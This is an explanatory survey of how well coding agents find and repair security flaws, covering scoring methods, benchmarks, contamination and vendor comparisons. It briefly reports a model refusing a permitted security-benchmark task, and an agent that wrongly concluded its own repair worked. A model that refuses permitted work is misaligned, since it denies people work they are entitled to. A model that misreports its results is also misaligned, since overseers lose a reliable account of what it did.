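# How reliably general-purpose coding agents find security flaws in code, and how scaffolding changes their detection rates

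## What does it mean for a coding agent to find a security flaw, and how is success measured?

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a defect in software that an attacker can reach and use to cause harm, such as reading private data, taking over a machine or knocking a service offline. Programmers have looked for these flaws for decades by reading code and running automatic tools, and in recent years they have also used large language models, especially coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for searching, reading, editing and sometimes executing the code of a whole software project (a repository). Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Both are general-purpose, so the same agent that adds a button to a web page will also check the page's code for security flaws on request.

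Published success rates for coding agents searching for security flaws range from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent. Much of the spread comes from what testers counted as finding a flaw and how much they told the agent about it beforehand.

### The agent, its loop and its scaffold

The model receives a request, such as "look for security flaws in this project", and a list of the tools it may use. It writes a few lines of reasoning and then a command, say a text search for every place where the project takes a file name from a user. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model delivers its report or reaches its step limit.

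An agent's tools can be very simple. In *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave their agent only three: one to list the functions that call a given function, one to list the functions it calls, and one to fetch a function's code. Current agents mostly work through an ordinary command line. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) logged one model's commands turn by turn. The model listed folders at the start, ran text searches throughout, and used the largest share of its turns to read files. Reading matters because an agent can judge only the code it has opened, and the repositories Yildiz and colleagues used have nearly 3,000 code files on average.

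A model's scaffold is everything around it, including the prompt, the tools, the rules that pick which code it looks at, and any later stage that checks its answers. Many sources call this a "harness". One elaborate example is DeepSec, the open-source scanner used in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026). DeepSec first uses fast pattern matching to pick out suspicious files. An agent then investigates those files in batches, and in a separate session the same model re-examines each reported flaw and keeps or rejects it, a step known as revalidation. At the other extreme, an agent with little help is the agent as shipped, given a short request and the code but no security-specific procedure, tool or information.

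### What a complete finding contains

Take an invented web service that stores its users' medical records. Two short pieces of code in two files deliver a record to the browser:

```python
# routes.py
@app.get("/records/<record_id>")
@login_required
def show_record(record_id):
    return fetch_record(record_id)

# store.py
def fetch_record(record_id):
    return db.query("SELECT * FROM records WHERE id = ?", record_id)
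```

The code makes sure that the visitor has logged in. It never compares the owner of the record with the visitor. Anyone with an account can change the number in the web address from 1041 to 1042 and read a stranger's file. A report that a maintainer could act on without further detective work has to state four things:

- where the attacker enters: the web address in `routes.py`, open to every logged-in user;
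- where the harm occurs: the query in `store.py`, which returns a record whoever asks for it;
- the path between them: the number passes from the address through `show_record` to `fetch_record`, and no check stands in the way;
- the type of flaw: a missing authorisation check, here on a key that the user controls.

VulnGym's annotations also consist of an entry point, a critical operation and a trace that connects them. Most tests require less, and an agent can get some parts right and others wrong. For example, an agent might report the query in `store.py` as an SQL injection, a flaw in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. This would be the right location but the wrong reason, because the question mark in the query keeps the number separate from the command. A test that checks only the file would still count it as a success.

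Even a flaw's location can be disputed, since the maintainers could add the ownership check in either file. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) count the files the maintainers changed in the real repair as correct, because a defender needs to know what to fix. Others mark the place where the damage happens. Li and colleagues, whose work Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) review in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found the repair and the damage in different functions for about a quarter of the flaws they studied.

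A finding must also describe a security flaw, not just a bug. Galea Curmi and Wilde distinguish the two by whether an attacker can trigger the bug. A crash that an outsider can cause with a malformed request is a denial-of-service flaw, while the same crash caused by a malformed internal settings file is an ordinary defect. Agents report both kinds together, so testers have to sort them before counting.

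### Kinds of flaw and ways of finding them

A CVE is the public record of a specific flaw in one product, while a CWE is a class of flaw, such as "out-of-bounds write" or "missing authorization".

Many of the classes concern memory. C and C++ programs manage their own memory, and mistakes in doing so can give an attacker control. An out-of-bounds write stores data past the end of the space the program reserved. A use-after-free accesses memory the program has already released. A null-pointer dereference tries to access memory through an address that points to nothing, which usually crashes the program. In an integer overflow, a number grows too large for its storage and wraps around to a small one, so the program may reserve too little memory for the data that follows.

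Other classes of flaw occur in any language. In an injection flaw, an attacker's text ends up in a command run by a database (SQL injection), the operating system (command injection) or another visitor's browser (cross-site scripting). In path traversal, a crafted file name leads outside the folder where the program should stay. In server-side request forgery, the attacker makes the server fetch an address the attacker chose. In resource exhaustion, a small request consumes a great deal of memory or time. Authorisation flaws, like the one in the medical-records service, let people do what a service's rules forbid.

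Automatic tools for finding flaws predate language models, and scaffolds often include them.

Static analysis examines code without running it. A typical analyser follows data from a source (an input that an attacker controls) to a sink (a dangerous operation) and raises an alarm if it finds no safeguard between them. It relies on a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. CodeQL and Semgrep are common static analysers.

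Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to provoke a failure. Symbolic execution instead treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions the program tests along a chosen path, and solves them for an input that would make the program follow that path.

Both need an oracle, an automatic signal that something has gone wrong. For memory flaws the usual oracle is a crash detector, or sanitizer, which adds checks to the program so that it stops at the moment of an illegal memory access. Without one, the program may run on with corrupted data and no visible symptom. ("Oracle" has a further use in this field: when a test supplies part of the answer, such as the file that contains the flaw, researchers speak of oracle information.)

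A proof of concept is an input or script that shows a flaw is real by triggering it. Some benchmarks, such as CyberGym, accept only a proof of concept, and the agent's input must trigger the flaw in the vulnerable version of the program but not in the repaired version.

These tools are poorly suited to finding the missing ownership check. A fuzzer could request records indefinitely without causing a crash, because the server does what it was programmed to do. A static analyser would find that the query is built safely. The code violates an invariant, a rule it is meant always to obey ("users see only their own records"), but that rule isn't written in either of the two files.

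### Recall, precision and the false-report rate

To score an agent, testers need a ground truth, which is a list of flaws they know are in the code. They describe the result with two fractions.

Recall = known flaws that the agent reported ÷ all known flaws

Precision = reports that describe real flaws ÷ all reports

Recall falls when the agent misses flaws, and precision falls when it raises false alarms. Many papers combine them into the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is low if either one is low.

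Suppose a repository contains 20 known flaws and an agent files 30 reports. Six match known flaws, 4 describe real flaws that nobody had listed, and 20 are wrong. Recall is 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent. If the testers check reports only against their list, precision is 6 out of 30, or 20 per cent, and F1 is 0.24. The table shows how the same work scores under other rules. In this example, only 3 of the 6 matches name the exact line. A second run of the same quality repeats 3 of the known flaws, 2 of the unlisted ones and 5 of the false alarms, so the two runs together yield 50 distinct reports.

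| How the testers score | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Only listed flaws count | 6/20 = 30% | 6/30 = 20% |
| Real unlisted flaws count too | 10/24 = 42% | 10/30 = 33% |
| Only listed flaws, exact line required | 3/20 = 15% | 3/30 = 10% |
| Only listed flaws, two runs pooled | 9/20 = 45% | 9/50 = 18% |
| Unlisted flaws count, two runs pooled | 15/26 = 58% | 15/50 = 30% |

So recall runs from 15 to 58 per cent for an agent whose ability never changed.

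Counting unlisted flaws makes precision more accurate, since a real flaw is not a false alarm, but it can inflate recall. The four flaws added to the list are there only because this agent found them. If a human audit later turned up 16 more that the agent had missed, its true recall would be 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent, which is lower than its first score. Recall always depends on the list of flaws used to measure it. Many benchmarks avoid this problem by naming one target flaw per repository and ignoring everything else the agent reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde object that such a score measures how well an agent finds a selected target and gives no credit for the breadth of its discoveries.

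Tests differ considerably in how closely an answer must match the known flaw. Ji and colleagues accept a location within five lines of the true one. *SecVulEval* (Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues, 2025) scored answers on 300 C and C++ functions in two ways. First, a program compared the model's verdict, "vulnerable" or not, with the dataset's label. Then the researchers checked by hand whether the model had named the right statement for the right reason. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 of 53.89 per cent on the verdict and 23.83 per cent on the statement and reason. Its precision fell from about 42 to 15 per cent, which means that many of its correct verdicts were based on something other than the actual flaw.

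When a test scores agents by the files they name, a useful answer can get a modest score. In the 500 tasks that Priyanshu and colleagues assembled, the typical repair changed three files. An agent that names only the most important of the three has full precision but a recall of one third, for an F1 of 0.5.

In a live repository there is no complete list at all. Testers can still check each report by hand, and the natural measure is then the false-report rate, the share of reports that are wrong or that nobody could confirm:

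False-report rate = (wrong + unresolved + unproven) ÷ all reports

In the worked example it is 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent. Galea Curmi and Wilde, who use this formula, count unresolved cases and blocked proofs against the agent, which errs towards strictness. The measure differs from the statistical false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that a detector flags. Calculating that rate requires a count of all harmless items, and nobody can say how many places in a large program are free of flaws. Duplicate reports must also be merged before the measure is calculated, because agents often describe one underlying mistake several times in different words. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore first grouped all reports by root cause.

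Some testers also check whether an agent reports flaws that aren't there. Priyanshu and colleagues run each agent a second time on the repaired version of the repository, where the correct answer is that the flaw is gone. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting located flaws best of the 27 models they tested, but it declared only 28 per cent of the repaired repositories clean. The tiny model Granite-4.0-1B declared all of them clean, but it had also located no flaws, so the two scores need to be read together. The check can also penalise a correct report, because a repaired repository may contain another flaw of the same class that nobody has listed.

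### The ladder of test settings

Scores also depend on what the agent receives at the start. The settings form a rough ladder from easiest to hardest.

On the lowest rung the tester shows a single function, and the model answers "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". There is nothing to search for.

At the next level, the tester names the file. Galea Curmi and Wilde did this with 21 files from CyberGym, a collection of known flaws in C and C++ projects. They gave each model the file that contained the flaw but no description of the flaw. The agent must still work out what is wrong and where in the file, and may have to consult other files to be sure.

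At the next level, the agent has the whole repository and a description of the flaw. An advisory, the public notice that maintainers issue about a flaw, often names the affected feature and sometimes the function. A description that gives only the class of flaw, such as "path traversal", reveals much less. Priyanshu and colleagues supply only the class, so their test is among the harder ones at this level.

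In the hardest setting, the agent gets a whole repository, with no hint and no guarantee that it contains a flaw. A security team scanning its own code faces the same conditions.

A detection rate on one rung is a poor guide to the rate on another because each rung tests a different set of steps. To report a flaw, an agent has to open the right code, recognise the flaw and decide to mention it. If it opens the right file in 80 per cent of cases, recognises the flaw in half of those, and reports 70 per cent of the flaws it recognises, its recall on a whole repository is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 28 per cent. If the prompt names the file, recall rises to 35 per cent with no change in the agent's skill. If the same agent opened the right file in only 20 per cent of cases, it would score 7 per cent on the whole repository and still 35 per cent with the file named.

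Agents lose a surprising amount in the last step, between recognising a flaw and reporting it. *VulContextBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell if a commit (a recorded change to the code) introduces a flaw. On 111 tasks, all seven models opened most of the code that mattered for the decision, but cited less of it as evidence.

Precision changes even more than recall between levels of testing, because flaws are rare. If a detector flags 80 per cent of flawed files and 2 per cent of harmless ones, about 98 of every 100 alarms are correct on a test with equal numbers of each. In a repository of 3,000 files with one flawed file, the same detector would raise about 60 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 76 would be correct.

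Results for GPT-5.5 suggest how much detection can vary with the information an agent is given. When told which file to examine, it found the target flaw in 14 of Galea Curmi and Wilde's 21 cases, or 67 per cent. When it was given a whole repository and only the class of flaw, Priyanshu and colleagues measured its recall at 22 per cent of the files to be repaired. The missing file name cannot explain the whole gap, since the programs, languages, scoring rules and budgets also differed. Priyanshu and colleagues allowed 15 commands per task, which is very little for a repository that may contain thousands of files.

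### Why scores on single functions misled

Until about 2025, most research studied the simplest form of the task. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection published in leading venues between 2020 and 2024, and 88 per cent of them treated the task as a yes-or-no question about one function in isolation. Scores were often high, and the best published technique had reached an F1 of 96 per cent on BigVul, one of the most popular datasets.

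Much of that was an artefact of how researchers had built the datasets. They usually collected commits that fixed a security flaw, labelled every function changed in those commits as vulnerable, and labelled the rest as safe. But a programmer who fixes one function may also rename a variable in five safe ones, which are then labelled vulnerable too. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked samples of 50 supposedly vulnerable functions from several datasets and found that only 24 per cent of the labels were right in Devign, another popular dataset. Earlier checks of four automatically labelled datasets, including BigVul, had put the figure between 25 and 60 per cent. Identical copies of some functions also appeared in both the training and test sets, making up as much as 18.9 per cent of the test samples in one case, so a model could score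 well by memorising them.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They labelled a function vulnerable only if the repair changed no other function, or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. They also removed duplicates and split the data by date, so that models were trained on older code and tested on newer code. StarCoder2, trained on BigVul, had an F1 of 68.26 per cent on BigVul's own test and 3.09 per cent on PrimeVul's. Training on PrimeVul raised its F1 on PrimeVul's test only to about 18 per cent.

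The PrimeVul paper also shows that the usual measures make a detector look better than it is. In PrimeVul's test portion, 25,216 of 25,911 functions are harmless, so a program that always answers "safe" is right 97 per cent of the time. The paper instead limits false alarms to 0.5 per cent of harmless functions and measures the share of flaws the model misses. Under that limit, StarCoder2 missed about 90 per cent, catching about 72 of 695 flaws while raising up to 126 false alarms.

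The influential pair test gives a model a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and the model scores only if it flags the first and clears the second. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did this for 12.94 per cent of pairs, compared with 22.70 per cent for random guessing. It flagged both versions in more than half of the pairs.

Risse and colleagues then tested whether a function can be judged vulnerable from its own text. They examined 300 functions labelled "vulnerable" by hand and confirmed 151 as the real source of a flaw. None of the 151 could be judged without outside information, most often what callers passed to the function or what another function returned. They also examined 90 functions labelled "safe" and could construct a context in which 82 of them would be dangerous. Likewise, `fetch_record` in the medical-records service is harmless if every caller checks ownership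 first, and a flaw if one does not. To explain the high published scores, they trained a simple classifier on only the word counts of each function. It reached an F1 of 86 per cent on BigVul, which shows that a high score on that dataset does not require understanding code. The experiment does not prove that the more sophisticated systems worked the same way, and on a third dataset, DiverseVul, the classifier reached only 11 per cent against a published best of 48.

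One remedy was to let the model read the code surrounding a function. Yildiz and colleagues built a test called JITVul from 879 CVEs in PrimeVul, restoring the repository around each function in both its vulnerable and repaired states. When GPT-4o saw only the function, it had an F1 of 66 per cent and judged both versions correctly in 1 per cent of the pairs. When it worked as an agent that could fetch callers and callees, it judged 18 per cent of the pairs correctly, but its F1 fell to 58 per cent. The better method had the lower F1 because the measure rewards flagging too much. On a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions, a program that flags everything gets a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 50 per cent and an F1 of 67 per cent.

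F1 is still a poor measure of detection for newer models. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on six sets of pairs. F1 closely followed how often a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) and was almost unrelated to how many pairs it got right (0.16). No model judged more than about a quarter of the pairs correctly on any set. They argue that a better baseline than a coin flip is a detector that flags every function with the same probability p. Such a detector gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), and backwards just as often. They therefore subtracted the number of backwards pairs from the number of correct ones. For 37 of the 68 models in their full study, the difference was statistically indistinguishable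 from zero.

Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six smaller open models. It ranked the vulnerable version of a function above its repair in 78 per cent of pairs of matched length, although the same models' written verdicts were at or near chance. The function text therefore carries a signal. This does not contradict Risse and colleagues, because telling which of two versions looks repaired is easier than deciding whether a single function is safe, and the classifier mainly detected the code that repairs add.

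Work at this level continues, but newer tests increasingly give an agent a whole repository and score the locations it flags. These tests still pair flawed code with its repaired version, and the agent should report nothing on the repaired repository.

### Contamination

Tests on known flaws have another weakness, which grows as models improve. CVE records, advisories, repair commits and the discussions around them are public, and developers train language models on public text, so a model may report a flaw because it has read about it. This contamination inflates recall, and evaluators can't tell from the model's answer whether it remembered the flaw or discovered it.

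Test builders try to keep agents from looking up or remembering known flaws, but none of their methods is complete. Priyanshu and colleagues withhold the CVE number and advisory text and cut off the agent's internet access. The model may still remember flaws from its training, and only 21 of their 500 flaws became public in 2026. Testing the agent on the repaired repository also gives some protection, since a model that merely associates a file with a CVE is likely to name that file in both the flawed and repaired versions.

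Testing models only on flaws published after their training cutoff is a stronger guard against their having seen the answers. Ji and colleagues used only advisories from November 2025 to April 2026, which they place after the cutoff of the models they tested. The margin is thin, because two of those models came out in June 2026, and the advisories will stop being a guard once developers train new models on more recent text. Researchers can also write new flaws for the test, as in ZeroDayBench, but that benchmark is small, with only 22 flaws.

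Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned a production program for flaws that had not been made public at the time of the scan. The program's source code was public, so the models may well have seen it in training, but without any note of where the flaws were. This design lacks a full ground truth because nobody has a complete list of a live program's unpublished flaws. Testers can count the flaws found and calculate a false-report rate, but they can measure recall only against what their own agents found. For now, an independent list mostly has to come from published records, which a model may have read in training.

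## How many known flaws do agents find with little help?

With little help, coding agents miss most of the known flaws in large, real programs. In most tests from 2026, they found between 2 and 23 per cent, even though the testers usually named the class of flaw to look for and sometimes described the flaw itself. Similar agents found more than half of the flaws in small teaching applications with deliberate flaws. False alarms were very common in 2025 but have since become much rarer.

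### Locating a flaw from its description

Ji and colleagues built the VulnGym benchmark from GitHub's public database of security advisories. They started with 3,632 reviewed, high-severity advisories, kept only recent ones for projects with more than 10,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), and dropped any whose vulnerable version they could not establish. This left 184 advisories in 23 repositories.

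Each advisory has one or more entries, 408 in all, each with its own entry point, critical operation and trace. An advisory has several entries when an attacker can reach the harm by several independent routes. Two reviewers separately checked whether an outsider could reach each entry point, whether the operation mattered for security and whether the steps of the trace were in the right order. A third, more senior reviewer settled disagreements, which were few. The agreement score was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Entries with wrong line numbers were corrected and reviewed again.

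In VulnGym, the agent receives the repository and the advisory's title and description, which can reveal a lot about the flaw. One of the paper's examples is a flaw in Open WebUI, a web interface for chatting with language models. The advisory's title includes the type of flaw (stored cross-site scripting), how the attacker gets in (prompts) and the setting that must be on ("Insert Prompt as Rich Text"). VulnGym therefore measures how well an agent locates a flaw that somebody has already found and described.

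The test is strict in other respects. An agent gets credit for an entry only if it names both the entry point and the critical operation, each within five lines of the annotated location. It may only list, search and print files, so it cannot run the program to test a suspicion.

Ji and colleagues sorted the entries by trace length and classed entries with traces of nine or more steps as hard. The hard group has 31 advisories with 46 entries, and they ran their three strongest models only on this group. They tried each model in Claude Code, OpenHands (an open-source coding agent) and MiniSWE (a deliberately minimal one). The table converts their percentages into the number of advisories, out of 31, for which the agent found at least one entry.

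| Scaffold | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 (9.7%) | 4 (12.9%) | 4 (12.9%) |
| OpenHands | 7 (22.6%) | 2 (6.5%) | 5 (16.1%) |
| MiniSWE | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

The best agent found 7 of the 31 flaws. Each flaw counts for 3.2 percentage points, and any one model's results differ between scaffolds by only one to four flaws. The widest gap is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which found 7 in OpenHands and 3 in Claude Code. If the two scaffolds were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about 30 per cent of such comparisons. GLM-5.2, by contrast, did better in Claude Code than in OpenHands. Across the three models, Claude Code succeeded in 11 of 93 attempts, OpenHands in 14 and MiniSWE in 15, differences too small to show which scaffold is best. MiniSWE scored the same with all three models, which the paper treats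 as a sign that it depends less on the choice of model, but in a sample this small the identical scores could also be a coincidence.

Every pairing matched the same number of entries as advisories, so no agent found a second route into any hard flaw. The 31 flaws had 46 routes in total. Maintainers who repair a flaw at the entry point can leave another route open if the report names only one.

Spending more did not help agents find more flaws. OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the most and was among the cheapest agent-model pairings, while OpenHands with GLM-5.2 cost the most and found the fewest.

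The three models have open weights, so anyone can download them, and they were weaker than the best closed models of the time. Ji and colleagues tested no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. To isolate the effect of model size, they ran four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in Claude Code, from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The two smallest found flaws only in the easy group. The 9-billion model found 7 of 110 easy advisories, 1 of 31 medium ones and none of the hard ones. The 27-billion model found 4 of the 31 hard ones, as many as GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 did in the same scaffold. The trend suggests that stronger models would do better, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

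### Where the search broke down

Across the nine pairings of model and scaffold, the agents succeeded 40 times and failed 347 times on hard cases. Ji and colleagues sorted the failures by how close the agent came to succeeding.

| What the agent reported | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong files for both entry point and operation | 93 | 26.8% |
| At least one right file, but no right line | 103 | 29.7% |
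| Right operation, wrong entry point | 80 | 23.1% |
| Right entry point, wrong operation | 32 | 9.2% |
| No usable report | 39 | 11.2% |

In more than a quarter of the failures, the agent's report mentioned neither of the relevant files, even though the advisory had described the flaw. Some of the other reports gave the right operation but the wrong entry point, which would still lead a maintainer to where the harm occurs. If the test had asked only for the operation, the agents would have succeeded in 120 of the 387 attempts, or 31 per cent, instead of 10 per cent. The strict rule therefore explains part of the low score, but more than two thirds of attempts would have failed even under the looser one. Unusable reports also account for some of the differences between pairings. OpenHands with GLM-5.2 produced 18 of the 39, which is much of the reason it came last.

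In three further tests, the agent receives part of the answer. When it receives the exact critical operation and must find the entry points that lead to it, the best pairing located 8 of 43 to within five lines, and the worst located one. When it receives the entry point and must find the operation, the best located 13 of 43. At most 11 per cent of the entry points the agents guessed matched an annotated one, as did at most 5 per cent of the operations.

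These scores are surprisingly low, since the agent starts from a correct location in both tests. Across the nine pairings, the agents located 33 entry points when they were given the operation, but 72 in the full task, where they had to find both. They located 70 operations when they were given the entry point, and 120 in the full task. The most likely reason is that only the full task included the advisory. The paper describes the smaller tests as supplying a code location and mentions the advisory only for the full task. If that is the only difference, a sentence or two in plain English helped the agents more than an exact line number. An operation such as a database query may be reachable from dozens of places in a large program, and a description of the affected feature narrows them down.

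In the last test the agent receives both ends of a path through the program and must fill in the steps between them. The agents recovered between 31 and 54 per cent of the annotated steps, and only 15 to 27 per cent of the steps they listed were among the annotated ones. A combined score takes the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the agent's trace into the correct one, divides it by the length of the longer trace and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that lists four correct steps of a nine-step trace, in order, needs five insertions and scores 1 − 5/9, or 0.44. The best average was 0.36. Part of the shortfall may come from the annotation, because two people can describe the same path with different intermediate steps. Even so, a maintainer has little reason to believe a report whose trace is mostly wrong.

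### What agents reported in real web applications

VulnGym's main scores measure only recall, so they provide little information about false alarms. Semgrep, a company that sells static analysis software, examined false alarms closely in an older experiment, *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025). Researchers ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini on 11 large open-source Python web applications, which total more than 800,000 lines of code. Both models have long been superseded.

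The prompt was short. It told the agent that someone had reported several flaws of a given class in the code, and asked it to find all of them, explain why they were real and repair them. The researchers repeated it for six classes of flaw on each application, then checked all 445 resulting reports by hand, often by attacking a running copy of the application. Claude Code found 46 real flaws in 330 reports, a precision of 14 per cent. Codex found 21 in 115, or 18 per cent. About 20 of the real flaws were of high severity. (Semgrep calls these percentages "true positive rates", but they are precision as defined earlier.)

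| Class of flaw | Claude Code: real / reported | Codex: real / reported |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ownership check | 13 / 59 (22%) | 0 / 5 (0%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 / 74 (16%) | 0 / 28 (0%) |
| Path traversal | 5 / 36 (14%) | 8 / 17 (47%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 / 65 (12%) | 8 / 23 (35%) |
| Authentication bypass | 6 / 58 (10%) | 5 / 37 (14%) |
| SQL injection | 2 / 38 (5%) | 0 / 5 (0%) |

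Claude Code's best class of flaw was the missing ownership check, as in the medical-records service described earlier, which security engineers call an insecure direct object reference. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent understands context. But ten of the 13 real cases it found came from one application, where all ten of its reports were right. In the other ten applications, 3 of its 49 reports were right, or 6 per cent.

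The agents did badly on SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which required them to trace the attacker's input through several functions and files to a dangerous operation. The researchers found that the agents often failed to recognise code that made the data safe, or lost track of the data between server and browser code. Claude Code often advised protecting database queries that were already safe, and some of its repairs to browser code broke the page.

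The prompt probably added to the false alarms. It included the claim that several flaws of the named class existed, whether or not they did, so an agent that found none had to contradict its user. The experiment could not measure recall because the applications were live software. The minimal-prompt scans that Galea Curmi and Wilde ran on a production codebase have the same limit.

The results also changed from run to run. The researchers gave Claude Code the same prompt three times on three of the applications, looking for missing ownership checks. On one application it reported 3 flaws, then 6, then 11, with only partial overlap. The researchers attribute this to the limited amount of text a model can handle at once, though they did not test that explanation. When an agent has read too much code, it replaces the older part with a summary, which can lose details such as function names. The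 inconsistency is a problem for security teams because many of their tracking systems assume that a flaw missing from the latest scan has been repaired.

Newer models raise far fewer false alarms. *3.5x more true positives* (Semgrep, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on open-source repositories whose real flaws Semgrep's researchers had listed. The models' reports were correct 71 per cent of the time for Opus 4.8 and 69 per cent for GPT-5.5, compared with 14 and 18 per cent the year before. Some of the improvement must come from the prompt, which Semgrep had tuned to describe common patterns, things to skip and a way of working through the code. Opus 4.8 still found only 12.6 per cent of the listed flaws, and GPT-5.5 found 9.2 per cent.

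Repeated runs agree more often too, at least on some flaws. In its VulnBench JS 1.0 test, Snyk, another company that sells a scanner, ran models five times each on JavaScript code and compared their findings with a list of flaws reported by its own static analyser. Of 158 findings by Claude that matched the list, 134 turned up in all five runs. Findings that did not match the list varied more between runs. The best model found 81 per cent of the list, but this figure measures agreement with Snyk's analyser and leaves out flaws that the analyser misses, such as many missing ownership checks.

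Recall is also high on practice applications. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) collects 26 Python applications that their developers made insecure on purpose, for teaching or hacking competitions, and labels 676 flaws and 120 harmless pieces of code that look dangerous. *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* (Hasan) later reported that, on the same applications, an agent using GPT-5.5 found 58 per cent of the flaws and one using Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 55 per cent, although it found at most 7 of the 31 hard cases in VulnGym. A scanner sold by Kolega, the company behind the benchmark, came first with 95 per cent.

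Flaws are easier to find in practice applications, which are usually small and contain many flaws, often of textbook types. Semgrep avoided such applications in 2025 because models have probably read both their code and the public solutions, and because file names and comments sometimes reveal the flaw. For a team with an ordinary codebase, the 9 to 13 per cent that Semgrep measured is probably the better guide.

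### Tests by companies that sell scanners

Three vendors have compared coding agents with their own scanners on known flaws, and in each case the vendor's scanner found the most. Moya, in *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark*, used 100 published SQL injection and cross-site scripting flaws and 100 decoys (harmless code that looks dangerous) from 52 codebases. A hit required the right file, function and type. Trent AI is a start-up that sells a platform for finding security problems in AI agents and the code they write, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding* (2026). It ran each tool three times on 28 CVEs. According to Clawdbytes' summary, a hit required the right class and a file that the real fix had changed. Claude Code named the right class somewhere in the repository 65 per cent of the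 time, but named both the right class and the right file only 8.7 per cent of the time. Semgrep compared direct prompts to the models with its own product, which uses static analysis to list the places worth examining and passes them to a model one at a time. Its account does not give the number of flaws or repositories.

| Vendor | Claude models: recall | GPT models: recall | Vendor's own scanner |
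|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Attacks | 8% (Opus 4.7) | 9% (GPT-5.5) | 19–72%, depending on the model inside |
| Trent AI | 8.7% (Opus 4.7) | 1.8% (GPT-5.3) | 25% |
| Semgrep | 12.6% (Opus 4.8) | 9.2% (GPT-5.5) | 43.5% |

These companies chose the flaws, the prompts and the scoring rules, and each has a product to sell, so the size of their lead deserves suspicion. Fluid Attacks' best scanner, for example, flagged 72 of the 100 real flaws but also 66 of the 100 decoys, so it barely told them apart. Codex flagged 9 real flaws and 2 decoys, and Claude Code flagged 8 real flaws and no decoys. The scanner found more real flaws mostly because it flagged far more code of both kinds. The same scanner told them apart better when it used Opus 4.8, flagging 47 real flaws and 30 decoys.

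The agents' own low recall is more believable, because three companies using different material arrived at similar figures, and VulnGym, which had no scanner in its comparison, found much the same. The flaws the agents reported were usually real, but they missed others because they looked at too little of the code or misjudged the right code. In one of Trent's cases, Claude Code examined the vulnerable file in the XWiki project but reported a different class of flaw from the real one.

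Some models also refuse security tasks. Fluid Attacks wanted to include Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model refused the task and passed it to Opus 4.8, so there was no Fable 5 result to score.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

An agent that finds a flaw can usually repair it, and a working repair is strong evidence that the agent understood the flaw. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested finding and repairing flaws together on 353 small projects in six programming languages. A team of AI agents built the projects, planted at least three flaws of one class in each, and wrote the hidden attacks that check the repairs. Each project cost about $0.64 to build. The typical project has about 1,000 lines of code in 28 files, a tiny fraction of the size of the applications in Semgrep's study.

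The agent receives the flawed project, its specification and a set of public tests for ordinary behaviour, but not the locations of the flaws or the hidden attacks. The specification can still reveal a lot. In one recorded case, the task input states that only registered callers may read files from a vault and that the program must check this separately from the file path. The planted flaw breaks this rule. The agent also knows that something needs repairing. SecProbe therefore tests whether an agent that knows the rules can find every place where a small program breaks them and repair each one without damaging anything else. It does not test whether an agent would notice a flaw unprompted.

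No agent reliably found known flaws with little help. Luo and colleagues paired nine models with two scaffolds and counted a success only when the repaired project passed every functional and security check. GLM-5.3 in the Terminus-2 scaffold had the highest success rate, at 28.33 per cent, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 26.06 per cent. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small 4, stayed below 12 per cent. Changing the scaffold moved the leading models' scores by one or two percentage points and left the ranking broadly the same.

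The pass rate understates how many flaws the agents found, because a whole project fails if the agent misses one of several flaws or makes one faulty repair. The hidden checks also award partial scores out of 100. The unrepaired projects averaged 44.5, and after the agents' work the averages ranged from 50.9 to 76.4. Of 253 classified failed attempts, 96 repaired only some of the affected places. Another 58 identified the wrong cause or location, 52 overlooked a rule about who may do what and when, and 24 broke something that had worked.

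A partial repair can look complete. In the vault case, the agent stopped attackers from using crafted file names to escape the permitted folder. But it left in place an exception for any caller whose name began with "public-", so an unregistered caller named "public-guest" could still read the restricted files. In another case, the agent wrote its own test for a replayed request and concluded that the repair worked because the program rejected the request. The program had rejected it for an unrelated reason, and a slightly different replay succeeded.

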